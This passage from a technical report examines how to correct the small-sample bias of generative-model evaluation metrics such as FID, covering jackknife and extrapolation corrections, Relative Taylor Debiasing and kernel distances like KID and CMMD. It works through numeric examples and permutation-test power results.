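For example, the numbers 2, 4 and 9 have an average of 5 and squared deviations of 9, 1 and 16, so their plug-in variance is $26/3 = 8.67$. Leaving out each number in turn gives pairs with plug-in variances of 6.25, 12.25 and 1, which average 6.5. The jackknife estimate is $3\times 8.67 - 2\times 6.5 = 13$, the same as the textbook formula gives by dividing 26 by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The correction is exact here because the expected value of the plug-in variance is $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance, and so has no $1/n^2$ term.

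### What the correction leaves behind

Most curved functions do have further terms, and for many of them no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. Cui and Liu (2025), in *A Black-Box Debiasing Framework for Conditional Sampling*, give a proof with yes-or-no data. Any estimator based on $n$ such outcomes assigns some number $p(k)$ to each possible count $k$ of yeses. If the true share of yeses is $q$, its expected value is

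$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} p(k)\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k},$$

which is a polynomial in $q$. Their estimand is a ratio, $\alpha q/(\alpha q+1-q)$ with a known constant $\alpha$, and no polynomial equals that ratio for every $q$. The same argument applies to an entropy, which contains logarithms. Chong and Forsyth note that an appendix by Bińkowski and colleagues implies the same for FID. A correction can make the bias very small but cannot eliminate it for every generator.

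A second-order jackknife also removes the $1/n^2$ term. It combines the full estimate, the average leave-one-out estimate and the average leave-two-out estimate with the weights $n^2/2$, $-(n-1)^2$ and $(n-2)^2/2$. With 100 observations, the weights are 5,000, −9,801 and 4,802. They add up to 1, but they multiply tiny differences between the three estimates by several thousand. These differences contain random error as well as bias, so higher orders tend to increase the variance. In small samples, this increase can exceed the gain from lower bias.

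Cui and Liu run a conditional generator on repeatedly resampled copies of its data and combine the outputs with smaller weights, such as 3, −3 and 1. For a fixed order $k$, they prove that the bias is of order $n^{-k}$ and the variance is of order $1/n$, but the constants can be very large. In their example with $d$ independent coordinates, the guarantee is useful only if $kd$ is far below $\log n$, which is about 14 for a million observations.

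All these methods assume that the bias is a series in $1/n$. If the bias instead shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1, the jackknife leaves about a fraction $1-\beta$ of it. For a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$, it removes half. It can remove far less of the bias in nearest-neighbour scores. The radius of a neighbourhood in 64 dimensions shrinks as $n^{-1/64}$, and if a score's bias shrank at that rate, the jackknife would remove less than 2% of it.

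Maxima, such as the worst of $n$ outputs, are a difficult case. The jackknife adds nearly the whole gap between the largest and second-largest values to the maximum. For values spread evenly between 0 and an unknown limit $\theta$, this removes almost all of the bias but does not improve accuracy, because the mean squared error is about $2\theta^2/n^2$ both before and after the correction. If large values become rarer towards the limit, the bias shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ and the correction removes only part of it.

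The jackknife does not work for medians and other quantiles. With an even number of observations, the average leave-one-out median equals the full median, so the correction is zero whatever the bias. With an odd number, the correction depends on the gaps between the three middle values. For the invented data 1, 4, 5, 9 and 12, the median is 5 and the leave-one-out medians average 5.9, so the corrected median is $5\times5 - 4\times5.9 = 1.4$. More data does not help, because the gaps shrink in proportion to $1/n$ but the correction multiplies the difference between them by about $n/4$. For a large odd number of Gaussian observations, the correction shifts the median at random by about 0.9 standard deviations of the data.

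### Uses around generative models

The jackknife is most useful when observations are hard to obtain and the formula is easy to recompute. An example is the importance-weighted autoencoder, which estimates the probability that a trained generative model assigns to a given image. The method draws $n$ guesses at the hidden variables behind the image, gives each guess a weight, averages the weights and takes the logarithm. The average is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the result is too low on average by an amount of order $1/n$. Sebastian Nowozin applied the jackknife to this estimate in 2018 and, according to Cui and Liu, reduced the bias to order $n^{-m}$ for a chosen $m$. A disadvantage is that the corrected estimate can err in either direction, whereas the uncorrected one is on average a lower bound on the true log-probability.

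*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses the jackknife while a language model generates text. Its algorithm samples answers with a probability proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the model's own probability for the whole answer and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. To choose the next token (a word or word fragment), the algorithm samples $M$ continuations for each candidate and computes a scaling factor from them. Each factor is unbiased, but a candidate's probability is a ratio computed from these factors, which has a bias of order $1/M$. The jackknife lowers this bias to order $1/M^2$. If we ignore constants, keeping the bias below 0.01 takes about 10 continuations per candidate instead of 100. The leave-one-out estimates reuse the same continuations, so the model doesn't have to generate extra text.

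With few continuations, however, a corrected probability can be negative. In a hypothetical example, two candidates have equal probability under the model and two continuations each. The first candidate's continuations contribute 0.1 and 0.1 to its factor, and the second candidate's contribute almost 0 and 0.9. The plain estimate of the first candidate's probability is 0.18, and the jackknife estimate is −0.19.

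Ensembles have a similar problem. An ensemble is a set of classifiers trained separately for the same task, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty about the right model. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The second term is unbiased because it is an average, but the first is too low on average. Measured disagreement therefore grows with the number of members, even if the new members are no different from the old ones. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, applied the jackknife to ensembles trained on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The corrected disagreement stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew. It still rose when there were fewer members than classes, because the uncorrected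 measure cannot exceed $\log\min(C,N)$ for $N$ members and $C$ classes.

Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable for small ensembles whose members make nearly certain predictions. Suppose two of three members assign probability 1 to one class and the third assigns probability 1 to another. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.64. Leaving out each member in turn gives 0.69, 0.69 and 0, so the jackknife estimate is 0.99, which exceeds the two-class maximum of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If all three members assign probability 1 to the same class, the plug-in estimate and every leave-one-out estimate are zero, so the corrected estimate is also zero, even if a fourth member would have predicted a different class.

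For the same reason, the jackknife does not solve the Vendi score's ceiling problem. If 100 outputs have nothing in common, the entropy in the exponent is $\log 100$, each leave-one-out entropy is $\log 99$, and the corrected score is about 270. A generator with a million equally likely, unrelated outputs and one with a billion would usually get about this same score, because a sample of 100 from either rarely contains a repeat.

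### From leaving one out to extrapolating

Correcting an FID by leaving out one image at a time is slow. An evaluator with 50,000 images would have to compute 50,000 more FIDs, each with a new matrix square root. Chen and colleagues found that one plain FID on DINOv2 embeddings took about 26 milliseconds to compute. At that speed, the leave-one-out scores would take about 22 minutes, while each of the correction methods they tested took at most 2 seconds on average.

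Rounding is also a problem, because the jackknife multiplies the difference between the full score and the average leave-one-out score by 49,999. For scores near 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart. The correction would magnify that gap to about 0.05, which is as large as the variation Chong and Forsyth observed between repeated FIDs. An evaluator would therefore need 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

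Removing larger groups avoids both difficulties. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are FIDs from $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, with $n_2$ the larger number, the combination

$$\frac{n_2F_2-n_1F_1}{n_2-n_1}$$

cancels any bias of the form $K/n$. Setting $n_1=n_2-1$ gives the jackknife weights. Choosing sizes that are further apart gives small weights and requires only two FIDs. This is *extrapolation*, because it draws a straight line through two scores plotted against $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images, and reads off its value at $1/N=0$, which corresponds to unlimited images.

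Generator A in the earlier invented example had an expected score of $8+150{,}000/N$. This is 14 with 25,000 images and 11 with 50,000, so the extrapolated score is $2\times11-14=8$, the true value. Generator B, with $9+50{,}000/N$, had expected scores of 11 and 10, which extrapolate to 9. B had the better plain FID at both sample sizes, but A has the better extrapolated score.

### FID-infinity

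Chong and Forsyth introduced the extrapolated score for image generators and called it $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. They generated a pool of 50,000 images, drew random subsets of 15 different sizes from it and computed the FID of each subset. The slope of a linear regression of these 15 scores on $1/N$ estimates $K$, and the intercept is $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. To check the method, they used the same line to predict the FID at 100,000 images and reported close agreement with FIDs computed directly. They also applied the method to the Inception Score.

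The 15 subsets overlap because they come from the same pool. Chen and colleagues show that the overlap does not change the bias or the order of the variance at each subset size, but the scores are not independent. The usual standard error of a regression intercept assumes independent points, so it is invalid here. Repeating the whole procedure on fresh pools gives a better measure of uncertainty.

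For their theoretical analysis Chen and colleagues use a simpler version, which splits $N$ images into separate sets of $N/3$ and $2N/3$ and computes

$$2\,\mathrm{FID}(2N/3)-\mathrm{FID}(N/3).$$

For generator A with 50,000 images in total, the two expected scores are 12.5 and 17, which again give 8. This version also makes the increase in variance easy to calculate. If the variance of an FID is proportional to $1/n$, the variance of the combination is nine times that of a single FID on all $N$ images, and its standard error is three times as large. Chong and Forsyth observed standard deviations of about 0.05 at 50,000 images, so the combination's standard error would be about 0.15. On the ImageNet generators, the plain FID's bias at that size was 0.63, so the combination would have a smaller total error despite the extra noise.

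Because extrapolation amplifies noise, Chong and Forsyth also tried to reduce the noise in each FID. The generators they tested turn a vector of random numbers into an image. Random vectors form clusters and leave gaps, so they used a Sobol sequence instead, which is a set of points constructed to fill the space evenly. Over 50 repetitions with 50,000 images each, the best version of this method reduced the standard deviation of FID from 0.058 to 0.044 for DCGAN and from 0.056 to 0.042 for BigGAN. The standard deviation barely changed for ProGAN, a generator of high-resolution faces. The average FID changed by at most 0.03, so extrapolation is still needed to remove the bias. The method also requires access to the generator's random input, which someone evaluating a commercial image service usually doesn't have.

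### When the line bends

Fitting a straight line removes only the $K/N$ term. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues with 5,000 dimensions and a true distance of 5, plain FID was 37.9 and the regression version of $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ was −9.1, although a distance cannot be negative. The smallest subset had only 5,000 samples, the same as the number of dimensions. At that size the $1/N^2$ and later terms are large, so the curve rises faster than a straight line as the sample shrinks, which makes the fitted line too steep.

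Fitting a curve instead of a line removes more terms. With 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 images, the weights 1/3, −2 and 8/3 cancel both the $1/N$ and the $1/N^2$ term. Take an invented generator whose expected score is

$$8+\frac{150{,}000}{N}+\frac{500{,}000{,}000}{N^2}.$$

Its scores at the three sizes are 23.2, 14.8 and 11.2. A straight line through the last two gives 7.6, while the three-point combination gives exactly 8. Removing more bias again increases the variance. If the image sets are separate, the combination's standard error is 3.9 times that of the FID at 50,000 images, compared with 2.4 times for the straight line.

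Chen and colleagues propose *variance-aware linear extrapolation* (VALE), which uses weighted regression to fit a polynomial of chosen order $k$ in $1/N$ and takes the intercept. $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ uses ordinary regression, which gives an FID from 5,000 images as much weight as one from 50,000, even though the score from 5,000 is much noisier. VALE weights each score in proportion to its number of images. At 50,000 images, this change alone reduced the typical error by 17% to 26%, depending on the embedding. Choosing better subset sizes gave a further reduction of 6% to 12%.

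In the simulation, extrapolation with ordinary regression gave 6.9 at second order and 4.8 at third order. The standard deviations were 0.029 and 0.045, up from 0.014 for the plain FID. This extra noise was tiny compared with the plain FID's bias of 33.

### Relative Taylor Debiasing

*Relative Taylor Debiasing* (RTD), also from Chen and colleagues, avoids creating most of the bias, whereas extrapolation estimates the bias from biased scores. For example, the square of a sample average is too large in expectation because the sampling error is multiplied by itself. The evaluator can instead split the sample in two and multiply the averages of the two halves. The two errors are then independent and their product averages to zero, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the squared true average.

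FID is not a simple square, but it has a series expansion made of products. RTD works in three steps:

1. It sets aside a large part of the images, the pilot sample, and computes a rough covariance matrix from them.
2. It writes the FID as a series around this rough matrix. The terms are products of two, three or more copies of the pilot matrix's error, and the series stops after a number of terms that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.
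3. It splits the remaining images into as many groups as a term has factors, and estimates each factor from a different group.

Every term kept in the series is then unbiased, so the only bias in this part comes from the terms after the cut-off, which are tiny if the pilot matrix is accurate.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how each method's error grows with the dimension $d$, assuming Gaussian embeddings and a known reference distribution. For $d=2{,}048$, the last column gives the number of images at which the bias part of the bound stops growing with $d$. RTD's bound has no such part, so the column gives $d$ itself.

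| Method | Order of the error with $n$ images | Images, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FID | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^2/n$ | 4.2 million |
| $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^3/n^2$ | 93,000 |
| Second-order VALE | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^4/n^3$ | 26,000 |
| RTD | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 2,048 |

They also prove that no estimator can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ for all such Gaussians, so RTD has the best possible rate. Each additional order of extrapolation multiplies the second part of the error by $d/n$, which shrinks it greatly when there are many more images than dimensions. With fewer images than dimensions, the bound gets worse with every order, and the proofs do not apply because they assume that $n$ is at least a constant times $d$.

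### The test on ImageNet generators

To check whether this holds for real images, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on their seven ImageNet generators, which included adversarial networks, diffusion models and models that build an image piece by piece. For each generator, they used 300,000 images to tune the methods and compute a stand-in for the true distance, then generated another 250,000 and split them into five test sets of 50,000. The table shows the average error on Inception embeddings, with RTD on the 300,000 images as the stand-in.

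| Images | $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ | VALE, 2nd order | VALE, 3rd order | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 40,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

All the extrapolation methods were much more accurate than the plain FID, whose error was 3.59 at 10,000 images and 0.63 at 50,000. Second-order VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ with 50,000. At 10,000 images, third-order VALE had seven times the error of second-order VALE because its extra variance outweighed any reduction in bias.

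RTD was the most accurate method at 50,000 images but failed completely at 10,000, probably because of the pilot sample. The series is certain to converge only if the pilot matrix's largest relative error is below 1. For Gaussian data, this takes about 12 pilot images per dimension, or 24,000 for Inception embeddings. If the pilot sample contains 80% of the images, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, a total of 10,000 images provides only 8,000 pilot images. Theoretical optimality therefore doesn't show which method to use with few images. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD at 50,000 images and second-order VALE at 10,000.

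The results also depend on the embedding. With DINOv2 and 50,000 images, second-order VALE had an average error of 1.26, compared with 1.36 for RTD, 1.58 for $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ and 6.94 for the plain FID. With CLIP, the average error was about 0.07 for both second-order VALE and $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$, 0.06 for RTD and 0.23 for the plain FID.

Because judging RTD against a stand-in that RTD produced looks circular, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison using $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ and plain FID as stand-ins. RTD still ranked first on Inception embeddings at 50,000 images. This is good evidence, but these comparisons would miss an error that both correction methods share at 300,000 images. They also tuned VALE on the same seven generators, using different images, so its advantage may be smaller on a new generator.

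A smaller average error doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The plain FID's bias at 50,000 images was nearly the same for all seven generators, so it mostly cancels in the difference between two scores, whereas extrapolation adds noise to each score.

### Subgroups with few real images

The ImageNet test covers samples several times larger than the embedding dimension. Medical images of particular patient groups are far scarcer. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) present CompDiff, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays for a requested age, sex and race. They wanted to know whether it could produce realistic images for combinations missing from its training data, such as Asian women over 80.

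The researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, in two sets of eight. For each set, they trained CompDiff and two competing methods three times. They then computed the FID between generated and real images of each missing combination, using embeddings from RadImageNet, a network trained on radiological images. CompDiff had the lowest average FID in all 16 combinations. Its FID averaged 2.4 points lower than that of RoentGen-v2, which puts the patient's details in the text prompt, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.7. It averaged 1.2 points lower than that of FairDiffusion, which reweights the training loss for different groups, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.6, which just includes zero. These intervals reflect variation between training runs. They don't account for the bias of the FIDs, and four of the 16 combinations had fewer than 120 images.

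Ibrahim and colleagues were aware of this problem, so they estimated the bias in each subgroup and adjusted the FID for it. The winning method stayed the same in 41 of 42 subgroups, some of which were present in the training data. With the Kernel Inception Distance, a score that has no bias from sample size, it stayed the same in 38 of 42. They left the four smallest missing combinations out of these checks. In the remaining 12, the full ranking of methods stayed the same in every case with the corrected FID and in 10 with the kernel distance.

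The agreement is better evidence for the ranking than for the corrected values. Within a subgroup, all the methods were compared with the same real images, so they probably shared much of the bias. A correction that removed only a small part of that bias, by similar amounts for each method, would also leave the same method ranked first. The kernel distance is the stronger check because it doesn't rely on estimating the bias of an FID.

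Corrected values are doubtful at this size because a subgroup of 150 images has only about one image for every 14 of the embeddings' 2,048 dimensions. The table below uses the earlier example of a perfect generator with standard Gaussian embeddings in 2,048 dimensions, whose true FID is zero. The expected scores come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix spread out. The last column is the two-point extrapolation from $N$ and $N/2$ images.

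| $N$ | Expected FID with $N$ images | With $N/2$ images | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.1 | 42.5 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 108 | 223 | −6.7 |
| 2,048 | 621 | 1,397 | −156 |
| 150 | 3,015 | 3,348 | 2,682 |

With 50,000 images, extrapolation removes almost all of the bias. When $N$ is close to the dimension, it overcorrects and produces a negative score, as in the simulation that gave −9.1. With 150 images, it removes only 11% of the bias, and the corrected score is still very large.

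The straight line fails at 150 images because the bias has almost stopped depending on $1/N$. Halving the sample raises the score by only 11%, whereas a bias of the form $K/N$ would double. The two scores are similar because both samples show no variance in most of the 2,048 directions, at least 1,899 with 150 images and at least 1,974 with 75. In this range, the expected FID is roughly $2d(1-\sqrt{N/d})$ and levels off near $2d$ as the sample shrinks. A line through two points on the flat part of this curve has far too small a slope, so its intercept remains close to the uncorrected score.

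Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so their bias is smaller than in this example, and extrapolation may remove a larger share of it. That share depends on how many directions have substantial variance, which 150 images are too few to determine. A plot that looks straight does not show that the extrapolation is accurate, because a short stretch of a curve also looks straight, particularly with noise on each point.

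Generating more images does not help, because there are too few real images. FID is symmetric in its two sets of images. In the Gaussian example, a perfect generator with unlimited output would still have an expected score of about 3,015 when compared with 150 real images.

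## Kernel distances and what they can detect with few samples

The Kernel Inception Distance, which the chest X-ray study used as a check on FID, belongs to a family of unbiased scores, meaning they are correct on average at any sample size. This makes them attractive when images are scarce, but with a few hundred samples the common kernel distances still miss some kinds of real difference almost every time.

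### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two embeddings. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three average similarities: between two random real images $x$ and $x'$, between two random generated images $y$ and $y'$, and between a random real image and a random generated one.

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(x,x') + E\,k(y,y') - 2\,E\,k(x,y)$$

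If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. To estimate the squared MMD from $m$ real and $n$ generated images, the evaluator averages over the sample but skips pairs that match an image with itself:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

Suppose the real embeddings are the numbers 0 and 2, the generated ones are 1 and 3, and the kernel is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$. The two real values are 2 apart, as are the two generated values, so each pair has a similarity of 0.1353. Three of the four mixed pairs are 1 apart and one is 3 apart, which gives an average similarity of 0.4577. The estimate is $0.1353+0.1353-2\times0.4577=-0.645$.

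A true squared distance cannot be negative, but the estimate is negative here because the two groups' values interleave, so they are closer to the other group than to their own. For a perfect generator, the estimates must average zero, so some samples must give negative estimates to balance the positive ones from others.

Some evaluators replace negative estimates with zero. *M3-Score* (2026), which presents a set of metrics for generated radiology images, does this and calls the resulting upward bias negligible. If the estimates for a perfect generator are normally distributed around zero, the bias is 0.4 standard errors. This bias hardly matters for a single score, but averaging the scores of many small subgroups would not remove it.

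### Why distinct pairs remove the bias

With one coordinate and the kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the two averages, the report's first example of a biased score. The square of a sample average is the average of all $n^2$ products $x_ix_j$. The expected product is $\mu^2$ for two different observations and $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ for an observation multiplied by itself, where $\mu$ is the true average and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. These self-pairs make up $1/n$ of the products, so they add a bias of $\sigma^2/n$.

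Without the self-pairs, every term has the right expected value, and so does the average. An average over distinct pairs or groups is called a *U-statistic*. Its terms are not independent, because each image appears in many pairs, but this affects only the variance. In the example with four numbers, putting the self-pairs back would raise the estimate from −0.645 to 0.22.

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that, at any fixed sample size, no estimator of FID is unbiased for all distributions. They used the same polynomial argument that Cui and Liu used for yes-or-no data. They considered a generator that draws each output from a distribution $P_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. An unbiased estimator can exist only if the quantity being estimated is a polynomial in $\alpha$.

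The squared MMD meets this condition. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022), a work on fair data representations that reuses the argument, gives the squared MMD between the mixture and $P_1$ as $(1-\alpha)^2$ times the squared MMD between $P_0$ and $P_1$. FID fails because it contains a square root. Suppose a generator outputs 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, and the reference has average 0 and standard deviation 1. The FID is

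$$1+\alpha-2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

which no polynomial equals for every $\alpha$. Corrections can still make the bias very small because, as Chong and Forsyth point out, polynomials of high degree can approximate such a curve as closely as one likes.

### KID, CMMD and KAD

Three kernel distances are in common use for images and sound. They differ in the embedding and in the kernel.

| Metric | Embedding | Kernel |
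|---|---|---|
| Kernel Inception Distance (KID) | Inception V3 | $(1+x^\top y/d)^3$, where $d$ is the dimension |
| CMMD | CLIP | $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ with $\sigma=10$ |
| Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) | An audio network such as PANNs | The same, with $\sigma$ equal to the median distance between pairs |

CMMD and KAD use a Gaussian kernel, whose *bandwidth* $\sigma$ determines how far apart two embeddings can be and still count as similar. The median heuristic sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between embeddings.

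Bińkowski and colleagues introduced KID in 2018 as an unbiased alternative to FID. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD. It argues that CMMD needs fewer images because it avoids estimating a large covariance matrix, and that it does not treat embeddings as Gaussian. KAD followed in 2025. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports that KAD was motivated by the small-sample bias of the Fréchet distance for audio.

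The argument for fewer samples rests on how fast the estimation error shrinks. If a kernel's values are bounded, as the Gaussian kernel's are, the error of the squared MMD estimated from $n$ samples is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension. But the true squared MMD between two different distributions can itself be tiny, and then even an accurate estimate is hard to distinguish from zero.

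Removing bias also doesn't guarantee agreement with human judgement. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version they stopped early to make its images worse. They generated images from both for 1,633 prompts, and three people rated each pair. The raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons. The full model also had the better CMMD, at 0.721 against 0.951 (lower is better for all the metrics here). But its FID was worse, at 21.40 against 18.42, as were its extrapolated $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ and its KID. Because KID is unbiased, bias cannot fully explain the disagreement with the raters. CMMD differs from KID in both the embedding and the kernel, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

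### The permutation test

To find out what a distance can detect, one needs a rule for deciding when a score is large enough to indicate a real difference. A *permutation test* provides one for any distance:

1. Compute the distance between the two samples.
2. Pool the samples, shuffle them and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the shuffled groups, and repeat this $B$ times.
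4. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the original one. If there are $c$ of them, the *p-value* is $(1+c)/(B+1)$.
5. Report a difference if the p-value is at most 0.05.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels "real" and "generated" are arbitrary, so the original grouping is no more likely than any shuffled one to give an extreme score. A permutation test at the 5% level therefore gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. Bias in the distance doesn't raise this rate, because the shuffled scores contain the same bias, so even FID can be used.

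The four numbers from the earlier example can be split into two pairs in three ways, which give estimates of −0.645, −0.124 and 0.769. The original grouping has the lowest estimate, so the p-value is 1. With three groupings, the p-value can never fall below 1/3. It can fall below 0.05 only with at least four observations per group, which allow 35 groupings.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. It depends on the kind and size of the difference and on the number of samples.

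### What 780 samples reveal

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured the power of the KID and KAD kernels in five embedding spaces. One contained folk tunes in musical notation, two contained audio clips embedded by different networks, and two contained Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 photos. In each trial, they drew two separate samples of 780 items from the same collection, altered one sample in a known way, and ran a permutation test with 500 shuffles. They chose 780 because the smallest musical genre in their data had that many pieces.

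There were three kinds of change. A mean shift moves every point by the same amount in the same direction. A contraction pulls every point 10% closer to the average. A rotation leaves the average and the total variance unchanged but alters which coordinates vary together. For example, two coordinates that used to rise together might now move in opposite directions.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski made the changes comparable by matching them on 2-Wasserstein distance, the measure that underlies FID. They could compute only a lower bound for the rotation, so the rotated sample was at least as far from the original as the shifted one. The table shows how many of 20 trials detected each change, as a range over the five spaces.

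| Change | Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | Cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 20 | 20 |
| Contraction | 20 | 0 to 6 |
| Rotation | 1 to 4 | 0 to 3 |

A test at the 5% level gives about one false alarm in 20 trials, so the detection rates for rotations are close to what chance would produce. With only 20 trials, four detections are compatible with a power from about 8% to 42%, which is still far below the power for mean shifts.

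Larger samples helped the Gaussian kernel. The next table gives the number of detected rotations on CIFAR-10 embeddings.

| Samples per side | Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | Cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The cubic kernel may be starting to improve at 20,000, but five trials are too few to tell. Finding no increase in KID with 780 images is good evidence against a mean shift of this size but almost no evidence against a rotation.

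These artificial changes are much subtler than the gap between most current generators and real data. Both default kernels detected a difference in all ten comparisons with real models, including generators against their training data and one model against another. The kernels' weaknesses matter more when the evaluator wants to know what differs, or which of two good generators is better. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared two music generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, using VGGish audio embeddings. Stable Audio scored better in 19 of 20 subsamples with the median bandwidth, but MusicGen scored better in all 20 with a narrower bandwidth, and the data do not show which ranking is right.

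They also tried to remove the effect of the mean by subtracting each group's average before shuffling. The cubic kernel then detected no difference between CIFAR-10 and images from a diffusion model in any trial with up to 10,000 images per group, while a narrow Gaussian kernel detected one in every trial with 780. These rates are only descriptive, because the subtraction makes the averages equal in the original grouping but not in the shuffled ones, so the test is not valid.

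### What the kernels contain

The cubic kernel's failure to detect contractions and rotations is surprising, because information about variances and covariances is part of its formula. If $u=x^\top y/d$, then $(1+u)^3=1+3u+3u^2+u^3$. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski use this expansion to write the squared MMD exactly as

$$\frac{3}{d}\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2+\frac{3}{d^2}\lVert\Delta M_2\rVert^2+\frac{1}{d^3}\lVert\Delta M_3\rVert^2.$$

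Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages, $M_2$ contains the average product of every pair of coordinates, and $M_3$ contains the average product of every three. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, with $d=1$, suppose the real values are −1 or 1 with equal probability and the generated values are −2 or 2 with equal probability. The averages and third moments are all zero, and the second moments are 1 and 4, so the squared MMD is $3\times3^2=27$. With unlimited data, KID would therefore detect a change in spread.

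Power depends on the size of this value relative to the random variation of the estimate. The weights $3/d$ and $3/d^2$ do not determine that ratio, because $M_2$ has $d^2$ entries and $M_3$ has $d^3$, so differences in them can be large despite small weights, and all three terms contribute noise. The scale of the embedding also matters. In VGGish, $u$ is typically about 20,000, so the kernel is effectively $u^3$ and its scores are not comparable with KID in other spaces.

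For a Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth, the squared MMD is approximately $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, so it mostly measures the difference between averages. If the averages are equal and both distributions are Gaussian, the largest remaining part is

$$\frac{(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_P-\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Q)^2+2\lVert\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q\rVert^2}{4\sigma^4},$$

where $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the covariance matrices. A contraction changes the trace, which is the total variance. With 2,048 independent coordinates of variance 1, a 10% contraction lowers each variance by 0.19. The trace term in the numerator is then about 151,000, while the other term is only 148. A rotation leaves the trace unchanged and affects only the other term. This fits the pattern in the experiments, although the formula is for very wide bandwidths and does not give the sample size at which a rotation becomes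 detectable.

### Noise floors

Papers usually report KID or KAD without a statistical test. To judge whether a score is large, an evaluator can measure a *noise floor* by repeatedly drawing two separate random samples from the reference set and computing the distance between them. The average of these distances estimates what a perfect generator would score at that sample size, and their standard deviation measures how much the score varies by chance.

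Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did this with 20 splits of 780 samples per side. The rotation moved KID and KAD by less than one of these standard deviations, and the mean shift moved them by 9 to 29. They also compared a real generator with its reference data once in each embedding space, and the scores were 48 to 744 standard deviations above the floor.

The floor also reveals a metric's bias. *What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026) reports an FID of 58.6 between two sets of 512 real ImageNet photographs. An evaluator who did not know this floor might take 58.6 for a poor score. Chen then optimised 512 images of visual noise to match the average and covariance of the real embeddings, and they scored 24.7. A score below the floor therefore does not show that images are realistic. KID has a similar weakness because it is zero for any two distributions whose averages, covariances and third moments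 match, whereas a Gaussian kernel distance is zero only for identical distributions.

A noise floor can mislead if the collection is stored in order of genre and the first half serves as the reference, because the two halves then differ in genre. Noise floors are also sensitive to near-duplicates. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed near-duplicates, about 3% of the points, from the folk music collection, some standard deviations at narrow bandwidths changed by a factor of up to 58, though the power of the permutation tests hardly changed. A score of "five standard deviations above the floor" can thus mean different things for two collections.

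### The Monge Inception Distance

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) offers another way to avoid large covariance matrices. Its Monge Inception Distance projects all embeddings onto a random direction, so that each image becomes a single number. It sorts the numbers for real and generated images separately, pairs them by rank and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for many directions, though a few hundred are enough. The score is the average over these directions, multiplied by $3d$ to bring it close to the scale of FID.

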